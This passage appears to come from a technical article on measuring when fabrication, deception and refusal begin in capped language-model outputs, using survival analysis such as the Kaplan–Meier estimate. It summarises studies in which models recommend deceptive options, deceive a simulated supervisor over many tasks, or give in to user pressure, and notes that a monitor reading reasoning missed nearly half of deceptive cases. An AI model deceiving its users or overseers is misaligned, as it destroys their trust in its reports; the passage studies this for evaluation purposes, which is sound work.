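The token cap often includes hidden reasoning, while the user sees only the answer. For fabrications in the answer, the clock should start at the first visible token, because the event cannot occur earlier. The limit on answer length then varies between outputs. Under a cap of 1,000 tokens, a model that reasons for 600 tokens has at most 400 left for its answer.

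Starting the clock at the first reasoning token gives every output the same limit and is the right choice for events within the reasoning. It can mislead for events in the answer, because a model that reasons for 5,000 tokens and fabricates in its first visible sentence would seem to have stayed honest for a long time.

An output cut off during reasoning adds nothing to the answer clock, but the evaluator should keep it in the data set and report how many such outputs there were. Otherwise the results describe only the prompts that the model could finish reasoning about within the cap.

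### Locating the onset

Obeso and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet extract the entities from each output, check them by web search and label each one "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". Claude sometimes returned passages that were not in the output, so the pipeline discarded any it could not match to the text. A human checker agreed with 84 percent of a sample of 50 labels. In a test on rewritten Wikipedia passages with 904 planted errors, the pipeline found 80.6 percent of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8 percent of the correct entities.

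A false-flag rate of that size matters more for onsets than for an average over entities, because a single false flag is enough to create an event. If an output contains ten correct entities and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is

1 − (1 − 0.158)^10 = 0.82.

A person should therefore check the flags in order from the start of the output and stop at the first one they confirm. The same check can separate fabrications from other flags. Obeso and colleagues count "Insufficient Information" as hallucination. Their labels also include wrong dates for real events, which the narrower definition of fabrication excludes.

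Checking the flags does not recover the planted errors that the pipeline missed. The pipeline correctly labelled every planted error it extracted, so the ones it missed were in passages it never extracted. If a missed passage is the first of several fabrications, the recorded onset is too late, and if it is the only one, the output appears to contain no fabrications.

Claim-by-claim verification can catch errors that involve only real entities, such as a false statement that a real senator blocked a real treaty. Systems such as SAFE and FActScore rewrite the text as short claims, then search for evidence to check each one. The rewritten claims do not line up with the original tokens, so the evaluator has to trace each false claim back to its sentence. The onset is known only to within that sentence.

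A judge model can also quote the passage where the behaviour starts. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) used this method for loops, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches the cap. Claude Sonnet 5 read each capped response and quoted the start of the loop, and software located the quotation in the tokens. Human reviewers then read every capped response in the test sets.

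Reviewers can agree with the judge that a behaviour occurred but disagree about when it began. The reviewers confirmed 97 to 99 percent of the judge's verdicts that a response contained a loop. They kept the judge's onset in 74 percent of the confirmed cases for Apertus, 92 percent for Llama and 87 percent for Mistral. For Llama and Mistral, most corrections were small, and 97 percent of the judge's onsets lay within 64 tokens of the reviewer's. For Apertus, the judge placed 10 of 139 onsets between 380 and 1,250 tokens too late.

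These rates may make the judge look more reliable than it is, because the reviewers saw its answer before giving their own and only one person read each response. Fabrications are also harder to recognise than loops, because a reviewer often has to look something up. De Negri and colleagues left out responses whose quotations they could not find in the text. Doing the same in an honesty evaluation would remove outputs in which the judge had reported a fabrication, so a person should locate those onsets instead.

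### Late alarms, early alarms and missed onsets

Some evaluators use streaming detectors, which score each token as the model writes it. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, measured how long such detectors take to react. The test set had 2,700 outputs, of which 943 contained a hallucination. The onset was the first token that human annotators had marked. Itkin set each detector to average one false alarm per 100 clean tokens.

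A recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier tokens, detected the onset 11 to 13 tokens late on average, compared with 31 for a simple linear detector. These averages cover only the onsets that were detected, which were 24 and 30 percent for the two versions of the recurrent network and 31 percent for the linear detector. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting the rest of the output, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens.

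Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, offer a likely reason for the misses. They used simple measures of a model's uncertainty to tell hallucinated tokens from clean ones. The best measures ranked the first token of a hallucinated passage above a clean token almost 80 percent of the time, but they did so for later tokens only slightly more than 50 percent of the time, which is close to chance. Half of the hallucinated passages were no longer than six to eight tokens, depending on the model, so a detector that misses the first token has few chances left to detect the passage.

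For an evaluator, missing a fabrication matters far more than detecting it a dozen tokens late. In the running example, 26 outputs contain a fabrication by token 1,000. A detector that caught 24 percent of them would find about six, and the other 20 would look as if they had ended cleanly or been censored. Since an evaluator doesn't need to work in real time, a sensitive detector can mark passages for a slower judge, which can then read back to find the true onset.

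Detectors can also fire before the behaviour begins. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) tested a safety monitor on 332 unsafe responses in which the harm began partway through. The median first alarm came 40 tokens before the harm. *NExT-Guard* (2026) compared two other monitors with human annotations on 300 responses, and both tended to fire before any unsafe content appeared. If the cap falls between such an alarm and the onset, the evaluator records an event that does not occur in the truncated text. A monitor may also be reacting to the prompt. At an intermediate stage in HaloGuard's development, 37.4 percent of false alarms came within the first three tokens of the response.

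### Onsets known only to an interval

A judge that checks an output every 100 tokens may find it clean at token 200 and find a fabrication at token 300. The onset lies somewhere in between, which statisticians call interval censoring. With the survival curve S(t), the probability of an onset after position a and no later than b is

S(a) − S(b).

For an output censored at position c, the corresponding probability is S(c), and an analysis can use both kinds of information together.

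If the judge checks every output at the same positions, the evaluator can treat the gap between two checks as one stretch and estimate its hazard, as in the table of 100 outputs, which uses stretches of 500 tokens. If the judge checks some outputs more often than others, recording each onset at the check that found it would make fabrications seem to start later in the outputs with fewer checks. When the cap stops an output before the judge finds a fabrication, the output is censored at its last check. For example, an output last checked at token 900 and stopped at token 1,000 is censored at 900.

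Binary search can narrow the interval with few checks. The judge reads the first half of the output, then a shorter prefix if it found a fabrication or a longer one if it didn't. Ten checks are enough to find the onset in an output of 1,000 tokens, provided the label never reverses as the prefix grows. Merrill and Srivastava used binary search to look for the earliest point where the probability of deception passed one half. Because that probability can rise and fall again, such a search can miss an earlier crossing.

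### The record to keep for each output

*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) tested twelve models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. The caps on answer length ranged from 200 to 2,048 tokens, and one model had no cap. The released data contained no stop reasons or token counts, so nobody could tell how many answers had hit a cap.

The logging software had also shortened the stored text to 200, 300 or 500 characters. Of 4,128 stored answers, 554 were exactly as long as their limit allowed. Those answers may have been complete when the model wrote them. The judge's input was also limited, so it received only part of some questions and answers. After Pall removed these limits and had the judge reassess 449 affected cases, 52 verdicts changed.

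Pall then reran the test with a 512-token cap and recorded the full text and stop reasons. Between 0 and 5.9 percent of answers hit the cap, depending on the model. The rerun could not recover the original test's truncation rates. One model was no longer available to new users, and Pall had to reach five others through a different service.

An evaluator should therefore save the full text of each output with its prompt, the exact model version and provider, and the sampling settings. The table shows the other fields for the three outputs from the legal example and for a new output, D, which reached the cap while still reasoning. A's length of 850 tokens is assumed.

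| Field | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stop reason | end_turn | end_turn | max_tokens | max_tokens |
| Reasoning tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Visible tokens | 850 | 700 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Last visible token judged | 850 | 700 | 1,000 | none |
| Onset, or the interval containing it | 300 | none | none | none |
| Later retraction | no | – | – | – |
| Label source | judge model, confirmed by a person | judge model | judge model | – |
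| Time on the visible-token clock | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Outcome | fabrication | clean natural end | censored | censored |

The last two rows are calculated from the others, so an evaluator who later changes the clock or the treatment of retractions can recalculate them without rerunning the models.

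## When fabrication, deception and refusal appear in long outputs

The number of cases a length cap hides depends on where in the output the behaviour usually begins. Researchers know more about fabrication than about deception or refusal, but most studies measure the share of false or unsupported claims at each point in a text. Estimating a hazard requires the position of the first such claim.

### Unsupported claims late in a response

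Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, had eleven open-weight models answer three sets of factual prompts. A Claude model split each answer into single claims and checked them, using web searches for two of the sets and a fixed collection of web pages for the third. Chakrabarti then fitted a model that amounts to

log-odds(claim is unsupported) = a + b × position + u.

Position runs from 0 at the start of a response to 1 at its end, and u differs between responses because some topics are harder. On the two web-checked sets, the slope b was significantly above zero in 20 of 22 cases.

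The table gives results for the Qwen3 models on LongFact++, a set of open-domain prompts from Obeso and colleagues. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

| Model | Unsupported at the start | Relative rise | Unsupported at the end | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.0% | 13.9% | 71.8% | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.3% | 48.5% | 56.9% | 18.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49.4% | 22.9 |
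| Qwen3-8B | 21.2% | 96.6% | 41.7% | 20.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34.1% | 15.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28.1% | 17.0 |

In percentage points, the 4B model deteriorates most, and the 32B model is still more accurate at the end of its answers than the 1.7B model is at the start. Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable because the relative rise is about eleven times larger for the biggest model than for the smallest. But the same percentage-point increase produces a larger relative rise when the starting rate is low.

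The relative rise matters when an evaluator caps answer length. According to the fitted curves, about 52 percent of the smallest model's unsupported claims fall in the second half of its answers, and about 61 percent of the largest model's do. Cutting every answer at the halfway point would therefore hide a larger share of the better model's errors.

These figures are hard to convert to tokens. The middle claim of a 200-word answer has the same relative position, 0.5, as the middle claim of a 2,000-word answer. A claim's relative position in a cut-off output can't be calculated at all, because the output's full length is unknown. The answers were also short. The Qwen3 models' biographies averaged between 4.5 and 8.3 claims each, so "late" could mean the seventh claim.

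### Errors that come in clusters

The share of unsupported claims differs from the hazard when errors cluster. Chakrabarti found that Qwen3-8B got the next claim wrong 65 percent of the time after an unsupported claim and 23 percent of the time after a supported one, a ratio of 2.85. Much of that gap could come from differences between topics, because a model that knows nothing about a subject will get claim after claim wrong. When Chakrabarti repeated the calculation on only the responses that contained both kinds of claim, the ratio fell to 1.71 for the 8B model (50 versus 29 percent) and to 1.08 for the 0.6B model.

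That check removes only part of the effect of topic. Suppose that 20 percent of claims are wrong in half of the mixed responses and 60 percent are wrong in the other half, and that no error influences the next. The pooled responses would still show an error rate of 50 percent after an error and 33 percent after a correct claim, a ratio of 1.5.

Clustering can make the share of unsupported claims rise even if the hazard of a first unsupported claim is constant. Taken at face value, the 8B model's figures give a 29 percent chance of error after a correct claim and 50 percent after a wrong one. The expected share of wrong claims is then 29 percent for the first claim, 35 percent for the second and 36 percent for the third, and levels off at 37 percent. So clustering could account for a small rise over the first few claims, but not for the same model's rise from 21 to 42 percent over a whole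 response.

It also means that an evaluator cannot calculate how many outputs are error-free from the share of wrong claims alone. In this example, about 3 percent of ten-claim outputs would contain no errors. If the same 37 percent of claims were wrong but the errors were independent, only 1 percent would.

Chakrabarti also intervened during generation. A larger model scored the candidate tokens, and wherever the two models diverged strongly, software lowered the probability of the tokens on which their disagreement was most unusual. This reduced the rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the response by 35 to 74 percent. When the software acted only between an unsupported claim and the next claim, it prevented 21 to 60 percent of second fabrications. These results show that later errors can be prevented after a first one. They are weaker evidence that the first error causes the later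 ones, because help from a better-informed model might have prevented them anyway.

### Three explanations for the rise

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words. The share of correct facts fell from 94.5 percent at 100 words to 90.5 percent at about 500. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as a virus, it fell from 98.1 to 96.9 percent. The team then used the biographies to test three possible causes of the decline.

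The first was error propagation, in which one mistake leads to others. Errors in neighbouring facts had a correlation of only about 0.1, and errors in facts further apart were not significantly correlated. In a second test, the team put a mistake into the opening sentence, such as a wrong birth date for Harrison Ford, and had the model continue. The rest of the biography was 91.2 percent correct, compared with 90.8 percent when the opening was unchanged.

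Zhao and colleagues call propagation weak and Chakrabarti makes it central, but their measurements differ less than their descriptions. If 9 percent of facts are wrong and neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.1, the chance of an error is roughly 18 percent after a wrong fact and 8 percent after a correct one, a ratio of more than 2. Chakrabarti found a lower ratio, 1.71, for Qwen3-8B. The birth-date experiment is better evidence against long chains of errors, but little in a biography depends on the exact day someone was born, whereas a model that has invented a court case still has to supply a judge, a ruling and a date.

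The second possible cause was the growing amount of text the model has to take into account. The team had GPT-4o write about a person's early life at various lengths and then write 200 words about the person's career. As the first part grew from 100 to about 400 words, the accuracy of the second part fell only from 92.5 to 92.3 percent. This makes context an unlikely cause over a few hundred words, but the experiment did not cover outputs of tens of thousands of tokens.

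The third possible cause was what Zhao and colleagues call facts exhaustion, in which the model uses up the facts it recalls most reliably and continues with ones it recalls less reliably. They compared 400 words on a single topic with 200 words on each of two topics. Splitting the text between topics raised accuracy by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points, for example from 82.5 to 85.4 percent for early life and personal life. They conclude that facts exhaustion is the main cause.

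The choice between these explanations matters for a censored analysis. Propagation requires an earlier error, so it cannot raise the hazard of the first fabrication, but exhaustion can. If exhaustion is the main cause, the hazard should rise while the model stays on one subject and drop when it moves to another. A long report on ten court cases might then have ten short rises in hazard, and a cap after the fifth case would hide about half of the risk. Cutting off a 5,000-word biography of an obscure judge at the halfway point would hide more than half, because the hazard would be highest near the end.

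The accuracy of a 100-word biography is also a poor guide to the accuracy of the first 100 words of a longer one, because the requested length affects what the model writes from the beginning. In one published example, the 100-word biography of an Indian judge gives February 2010 as the date he became chief justice of a state high court. The 200-word version gives 2009, which the checkers marked as unsupported. A model usually has no information about the cap that will stop it, so an evaluator studying what a cap cuts off should truncate long outputs rather than request shorter ones.

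### The last part of a summary

Summaries allow a cleaner test, because the source document contains all the facts the model needs. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) divided each summary into five equal parts and had a separate model score how well the source supported each fact, from 0 to 1. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote long summaries of about 3,000-token Wikipedia texts, the five parts averaged 0.75, 0.70, 0.69, 0.65 and 0.58, in order. Across source lengths from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, the last part scored 0.03 to 0.12 below the average of the other four.

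Mistral-7B differed in that the first part of its summaries was often the least faithful, and the gap for the last part ranged from 5.5 points worse to 2.3 points better. Human-written summaries became less faithful in the middle and then recovered, so weak endings are not inherent to summaries.

Yang and colleagues suggest that a model goes wrong when it relies too much on its own earlier text. They measured attention, the weight a model puts on each piece of text as it writes. Llama gave the last sentence of its summary nearly four times as much attention as the first or middle one, while Mistral treated the three alike. Two models are too few to establish the explanation, and the result of one attempted remedy also counts against it. A decoding method meant to keep a summary consistent with its source raised the scores of the first four parts but left the last at 0.64. Summarising the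 document in chunks and merging the results worked better, raising the last part to 0.75.

Most of the models also made more errors at the end of short summaries of 100 to 200 words. If errors cluster at the end of an output and not at a particular token count, a cap removes the part where they are most common. An output that would have run to 2,000 tokens but is cut off at 1,000 would then lack this error-prone ending, while one that ends naturally at 1,000 tokens would include it.

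### A study that found no rise

Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, found no systematic increase in false claims toward the end of an output. They mainly compared methods of detecting false claims and examined position as a side question. Their result still counts against Chakrabarti's estimate, because both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B on WildHallucinations, a collection of questions about things real chatbot users had asked about. Chakrabarti estimated that the share of unsupported claims rose from about 45 to 87 percent, a relative increase of 91.5 percent.

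Length does not explain the disagreement well. Vazhentsev and colleagues plot results for outputs of up to 12 claims, and they had too few longer ones to reach firm conclusions about them. Chakrabarti capped the relevant answers at 512 tokens, so they cannot have been very long either.

The choice of questions probably explains some of the difference. Chakrabarti used 48 subjects of middling difficulty and left out those that models nearly always get right or nearly always get wrong, because such answers have little room to get better or worse. Vazhentsev and colleagues used all 7,917 questions in the collection. If the error rate rises by 20 points in a quarter of the outputs and stays flat in the rest, the pooled curve rises by only 5 points, which is easy to miss on a graph.

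The labels differ even more. In Chakrabarti's data, 62 percent of this model's claims were unsupported. Vazhentsev and colleagues' results imply a figure near 18 percent, because that was the average precision of a detector that did no better than chance, and such a detector's average precision is about equal to the share of claims that are false. The 44-point gap is probably too large to come from the choice of subjects alone. Chakrabarti's judge counted a claim as unsupported if it was missing from about ten stored web pages, even if it was true. Under that rule, an answer that moves from famous facts to obscure ones would seem to get worse even if all its claims were true.

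Vazhentsev and colleagues also removed 21 percent of the claims because they made no sense on their own, such as "He rose to international fame." Pronouns are more common after a text has introduced its subject, so this filter probably removed more late claims than early ones. Running both labelling procedures on the same outputs would be the simplest way to settle the matter. Until someone does, evaluators can treat a rise in fabrication with position as likely for single-topic factual writing but should not assume it for a new model or task.

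### How much fabrication a short cap hides

The overall level of the hazard matters at least as much as its slope. If 11 percent of claims are unsupported, as at the start of Qwen3-32B's answers, and errors are independent, half of all outputs will contain an unsupported claim by the sixth claim. A cap that allows 20 claims would miss few of these outputs. If the figure is 1 percent, it takes 69 claims to reach half. Outright fabrication is rarer than unsupported claims, and better models fabricate less, so a short cap misses the largest share of outputs with fabrication in the evaluations where the measured rate is lowest.

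A rising hazard makes the problem worse. Suppose a model writes 40 claims per output and the hazard of a first fabrication rises steadily from 1 percent at the first claim to 2.5 percent at the last, the same proportional rise as for Qwen3-32B. By the end, 51 percent of the outputs contain a fabrication. An evaluator who caps outputs at 20 claims sees a fabrication in 24 percent of them. Assuming that the second half is as risky as the first raises the estimate to 42 percent, which is still 9 points too low.

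### Deceptive answers late in the reasoning

Merrill and Srivastava's commitment junctures, the points where a model turned sharply toward deception, came on average more than halfway through its reasoning. Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with a different method in *Think Before You Lie*. They gave models dilemmas in which honesty has a downside. In one, a manager praises the user for a colleague's analysis, and the user would lose a raise by correcting the mistake. The model has to recommend either the honest or the deceptive option.

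To see how the recommendation developed, the team interrupted the reasoning after each sentence, made the model answer and measured the probabilities of the two options. They recorded when the model's eventual answer first appeared and when the answer stopped changing. Deceptive answers appeared later than honest ones and took longer to settle. Both kinds usually settled well before the reasoning ended.

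These timings come only from cases where reasoning changed the answer that the model would have given immediately. They exclude cases where the model would have recommended deception from the start and never changed its answer, so the typical deceptive answer may form earlier than the results suggest. In many cases, the instruction to reason was also enough to switch the model to honesty before it had written a word, which gave honest answers a head start. The results are also about models recommending a lie to a user, which is different from lying to the user.

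Even so, the results give reason for caution about forcing an answer when an output is cut off during reasoning. Models in the study became more honest the longer they reasoned, so an early answer may be a deceptive one that the model would have abandoned. In other cases, the early answer is honest and the deceptive one comes later. These two errors need not cancel out, and the evaluator cannot tell from the forced answer which has occurred.

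Reading the unfinished reasoning does not solve the problem. Yuan and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash excerpts of Gemma 3 27B's reasoning, averaging 996 words and cut just before the decision, and asked it to predict the outcome. Gemini correctly predicted the outcome for 97 percent of the traces that ended in honesty and 53 percent of those that ended in deception. The paper describes the second figure as no better than chance, which somewhat understates the quality of the predictions. Half of the traces were deceptive, so when Gemini predicted deception it was right about 95 percent of the time. But it missed nearly half of the deceptive cases. An evaluator who treated unremarkable reasoning as a sign of honesty would likewise miss deception in outputs that a cap stopped before the answer.

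### Deception over many rounds

Conversations with several rounds also raise the question of whether a model that has been honest so far becomes more likely to deceive as the work goes on. In *LH-Deception*, each model worked through 14 linked consulting tasks for a simulated supervisor, with up to three attempts at each task. The share of interactions that an auditor marked as deceptive ranged from 21 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79 percent for DeepSeek V3-0324.

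The models that deceived more also left the supervisor less satisfied. A task ended early only if the supervisor was satisfied, so the more deceptive models would tend to have longer runs. An evaluator comparing models would then find more deception in longer interactions even if no model became more deceptive with time, because the length of a run depends partly on the model's behaviour.

Comparing early and late tasks within a run would not give a clean hazard either, because the tasks change. The first tasks involve market research and the last involves a launch plan, and random events add pressure along the way. In the two models examined more closely, deception generally increased with pressure, although GPT-4o became more honest at the highest level. To estimate a hazard, an evaluator would have to work from the first deceptive interaction in each run and shuffle the tasks where their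 order can be changed.

The published rates suggest that the first deception usually comes early. If each interaction had an independent 21 percent chance of being deceptive, half of Claude Sonnet 4's runs would contain a deception by the third interaction and 97 percent by the fourteenth. The real runs varied more in their deception rate. The standard error over 20 runs implies a standard deviation of about 0.15, while independent interactions would produce at most 0.11. Some runs were therefore more honest than this calculation allows, and a short cap would be most likely to hide a first deception in those runs.

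The study's case descriptions include "chains of deception", in which a model drifts from its instructions and eventually makes things up. A short run could correctly record when such a chain starts but understate its severity, because the run ends before the worst part.

### Refusals at the start and refusals after reasoning

When a chat model without a reasoning stage refuses, it usually does so at once. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) note that such a model's reply begins with its first token, and they cite earlier work showing that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens. The hazard of refusal is therefore high in the opening sentence and low afterwards. A cap of 100 tokens would catch most refusals, and a model that has complied for 1,000 tokens will probably not refuse later.

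Whether a reasoning model will refuse can be settled at any point before it replies. Yamaguchi and colleagues ran 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts through four open models, generating five chains of reasoning per prompt and five replies per chain. They scored each reply from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. Replies to the same prompt varied much less when they shared a chain, so the reasoning affects whether the model refuses. For GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation among replies from the same chain was 0.003.

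To find where the outcome was decided, the team cut the reasoning after each sentence and had the model finish it ten times. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the ten outcomes usually agreed after the first few sentences, and often after the first. In GPT-OSS-20B, they converged more gradually over the whole chain. The difference may come from training. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B to work through safety policies in its reasoning, whereas the distilled model was trained to imitate another model's outputs and had no documented safety training of that kind.

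The timings come from 32 prompts per model, chosen because different chains on the same prompt led to opposite outcomes. The models refused many other prompts every time, so those outcomes may have been settled before the reasoning began. The team also excluded the small fraction of chains that hit the token limit. These were the longest chains, and if some would have ended in a late decision to refuse, the results make refusals look slightly earlier than they are.

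When a model decides to refuse during its reasoning, the user does not yet see a refusal. Reasoning models may refuse as soon after the first visible token as chat models do, but if the token cap also counts reasoning tokens, it can stop the model before it has refused.

Less is known about refusals in the middle of an answer. Yamaguchi and colleagues scored each reply as a whole and did not record where the refusal occurred. Prompts with several parts, only one of them objectionable, would produce more of these refusals, and their position would depend largely on where the evaluator placed the objectionable part.

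## The Kaplan–Meier estimate when outputs have different caps

The hazard of a first fabrication may rise or fall along an output, or jump when the subject changes, and an evaluator rarely knows which to expect. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, the usual estimate of a survival curve from censored data, assumes no particular shape for the hazard. Kaplan and Meier (1958) developed it in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* for cases such as surgical patients who lose touch with their doctors and vacuum tubes removed from a test early. Böhmer had proposed the same estimate in 1912, but later writers overlooked it.

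### Getting through one stretch after another

The probability of reaching token 1,000 without a fabrication is the probability of getting through the first 500 tokens, multiplied by the probability that an output still at risk gets through the next 500.

An evaluator can estimate the factors from different sets of outputs. An output that the cap stopped at token 1,000 gives complete evidence about the first two stretches but none about the third, so it counts only toward the first two factors.

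If n is the number of outputs at risk at the start of a stretch and d is the number that first fabricate in it, the estimate after k stretches is

S = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − d_k/n_k).

The Kaplan–Meier estimate is the survival formula from the first section, with the observed share d/n in place of each true hazard. It adjusts for censoring only through the at-risk count n, which leaves out a cut-off output for the stretches after its cut.

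An evaluator who knows the exact onsets does not have to choose stretches, because each fabrication gets its own and contributes a factor of (n − 1)/n. Stretches without a fabrication contribute a factor of 1, so the curve drops only at observed onsets. If one output fabricates at the same token where a cap stops another, Kaplan and Meier's convention places the fabrication first, so the capped output still counts as at risk.

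### Seventy-three percent by token 2,000

The next table applies the formula to the running example of 100 outputs, half capped at 1,000 tokens and half at 2,000. For now, it treats the 25 clean natural ends as censored, like the cut-offs.

| Tokens | At risk at the start | First fabrications | Share that got through | Survival by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | 100 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
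| 501–1,000 | 80 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 1,001–1,500 | 28 | 7 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 1,501–2,000 | 14 | 7 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

The last figure is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.27, so an estimated 73 percent of outputs would have fabricated by token 2,000 if none had ended earlier. This hypothetical share differs from the share that actually fabricate, because an output can't fabricate after it ends naturally.

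The estimate also assumes independent censoring, meaning that outputs that stopped at a given position would have had the same later hazards as those that continued. Kaplan and Meier warn that in practice this assumption "deserves careful scrutiny".

The table doesn't show where in each stretch the clean endings fell. The 73 percent estimate assumes that they all came after the fabrications in the same stretch. If they all came before, the at-risk counts would be 90, 72, 21 and 14, and the estimate would be 77 percent. Subtracting half of the clean endings from each count, a compromise that Kaplan and Meier recommend for its simplicity, gives 75 percent. Exact positions would remove the ambiguity. The cut-offs don't add to it, because they fall at the end of a stretch.

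A survival curve can never rise, so a rising result shows an error. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, used such a curve to study how far a model gets before swapping one token for another likely one would change its final answer. Their printed formula subtracts the product of the hazards from 1. With the hazards in the table, survival would rise from 90 percent after the first stretch to 98 percent after the second and 99.75 percent after the fourth.

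### One cap for every output

If every output has the same cap and nothing else stops an output early, the Kaplan–Meier estimate adds nothing to a simple count. Suppose that 100 outputs all have a cap of 1,000 tokens and none ends naturally before it. Ten fabricate in the first 500 tokens and 18 in the next 500. The estimate is

90/100 × 72/90 = 72/100.

The 90s cancel because every output that got through the first stretch was at risk in the second. The same happens with any number of stretches, so the curve always equals the plain fraction of outputs still free of fabrication.

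When every output in the running example has a cap of 1,000, 26 percent of outputs fabricate and the Kaplan–Meier estimate is 28 percent. The two-point gap comes entirely from treating outputs that ended naturally as censored.

The estimate is undefined past the last position that the evaluator observed, unless the last output at risk fabricated there. Where it is undefined, Kaplan and Meier note only that survival must lie between zero and the last estimated value. In their example, half the items in a sample die within a day and the other half are still alive after 1,000 days. The right report is 50 percent survival at 1,000 days, with no figure beyond that.

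*SPINE* (2026), which tests whether models give in to sustained pressure from a user, caps every dialogue at 25 turns. A dialogue ends earlier only if the model abandons the correct answer. The benchmark reports the fraction of dialogues in which the model gave in, and a Kaplan–Meier curve would give the same figure at turn 25.

*SPINE* also averages the turn at which the model gave in, counting dialogues where it held out as 25. Statisticians call this average a restricted mean, and it equals the area under the survival curve up to the cap. It depends on both how often and how fast a model gives in, although the benchmark presents it as a measure of speed alone. A model that gives in at turn 1 in a fifth of dialogues and holds out in the rest would average 20.2 turns, almost the same as a model that always gives in at turn 20. Kaplan and Meier advise reporting the share that survived to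 the limit alongside any such mean, which here would be 80% for the first model and zero for the second.

Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, also used a common cap, 4,096 tokens for answers to mathematics questions. They fitted a survival model to the times at which ten model configurations finished with right or wrong answers, and checked its curves against the plain fractions of responses that were right, wrong or unfinished at each length. Those fractions need no correction when there is a single cap. Unlike the fractions, the survival model can predict results for new questions from their text, and Jiang and colleagues limit those predictions to the first 4,096 tokens.

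### What different caps add

Kaplan and Meier show the benefit of unequal limits with a test that starts with 100 items in 1955 and adds 1,000 more a year later. In each group's first year, 70 items from the first group and 750 from the second fail. Of the 30 items left in the first group, 15 fail in their second year, and the test ends before the second group reaches its second year.

The first group alone gives a two-year survival rate of 15 percent. The second group cannot contribute to the second-year estimate, but it greatly improves the first-year estimate. Across both groups, 280 of 1,100 items survived the first year, or 25.5 percent. Half of the items observed in the second year survived it, so the combined two-year estimate is 12.7 percent.

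Keeping only the items whose two-year outcome is known would be a serious mistake. That would leave 15 survivors and 835 failures, a survival rate of 1.8 percent, which Kaplan and Meier call absurd. Items from the second group can count as failures but never as survivors, because nobody watched them for two years. In the running example, the same rule would keep 40 outputs that fabricated and 7 that reached token 2,000 without fabricating, giving a fabrication rate of 85 percent instead of 73 percent.

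An evaluator can also make this mistake by drawing a separate curve for each prompt and averaging the curves. Kaplan and Meier show that if each curve comes from one item, averaging the curves that are defined at a given time gives exactly the same result as the faulty calculation. Averages of curves from very small groups also tend to be biased, so an evaluator with two or three outputs per prompt should pool the outputs from all prompts into one curve.

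Since evaluators set the caps themselves, they can also use a simpler method, which Kaplan and Meier call the reduced-sample estimate. To estimate survival to token 2,000, it takes only the outputs whose cap was at least 2,000, including those that fabricated early, and calculates the fraction of these that survived. This estimate is unbiased if there is no other censoring. But it requires a known cap for every output, and it discards all the information about early text from outputs with lower caps.

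Conversations often differ in length even when no one planned different caps. *CulSTAR* (2026) trains models to respect a user's cultural requirements, such as taboos and ritual norms, throughout a long conversation. Its evaluation uses Kaplan–Meier curves for the first violation and censors each record at its own length. For Llama-3.1-8B speaking the users' native languages, training raised survival to turn 5 from 13.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval 11.8 to 15.4) to 40.6 percent (37.6 to 43.6). Each conversation had between 10 and 20 planned stages, so the curves are based on fewer and fewer conversations as they approach turn 20.

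The estimate can also measure how quickly a detector raises an alarm. *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis* (2026) uses it for detectors that look for a sudden change in a sequence. If the sequence ends before the alarm, the delay is censored at the distance from the change to the end. Itkin's tests of hallucination detectors either left missed onsets out of the average delay or counted the delay for each as the rest of the output. Censoring the misses would avoid both choices, though the result would describe a detector that could keep running after the output ended.

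### Nagpal's test on output length

Nagpal, of Meta Superintelligence Labs, used the Kaplan–Meier estimate to find out how long language models' outputs would be without a limit. The event in this study is the natural end of an output, not misbehaviour, but the study is still useful for evaluating fabrication because the arithmetic is the same for any event. Kaplan and Meier note that an analyst can swap the roles of event and loss to study the losses in the same data.

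A small example has eight outputs that share a context window of 512 tokens with their prompts. Three end naturally and five run out of room. To estimate the share of outputs that end within 256 tokens, Nagpal compared three methods:

- Dropping the five truncated outputs gives 3 out of 3, or 100 percent.
- Treating the truncated outputs as if they had ended at the cut gives 7 out of 8, or 87.5 percent.
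- The Kaplan–Meier estimate is 45.3 percent.

The last figure is 1 − (7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4) = 0.453, because one output ended naturally when eight were still running, another when six were, and another when four were. The example shows how much the methods' estimates can differ, but eight outputs are too few to show which method is right.

Nagpal used a collection of chatbot conversations whose full lengths were already known, treating the last reply in each conversation as the output and everything before it as the prompt. Nagpal then imposed a 512-token window, cutting each reply at 512 tokens minus the length of its prompt. The true share of replies at most 256 tokens long was 0.491.

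| Method | Estimate, training split | Error | Estimate, test split | Error |
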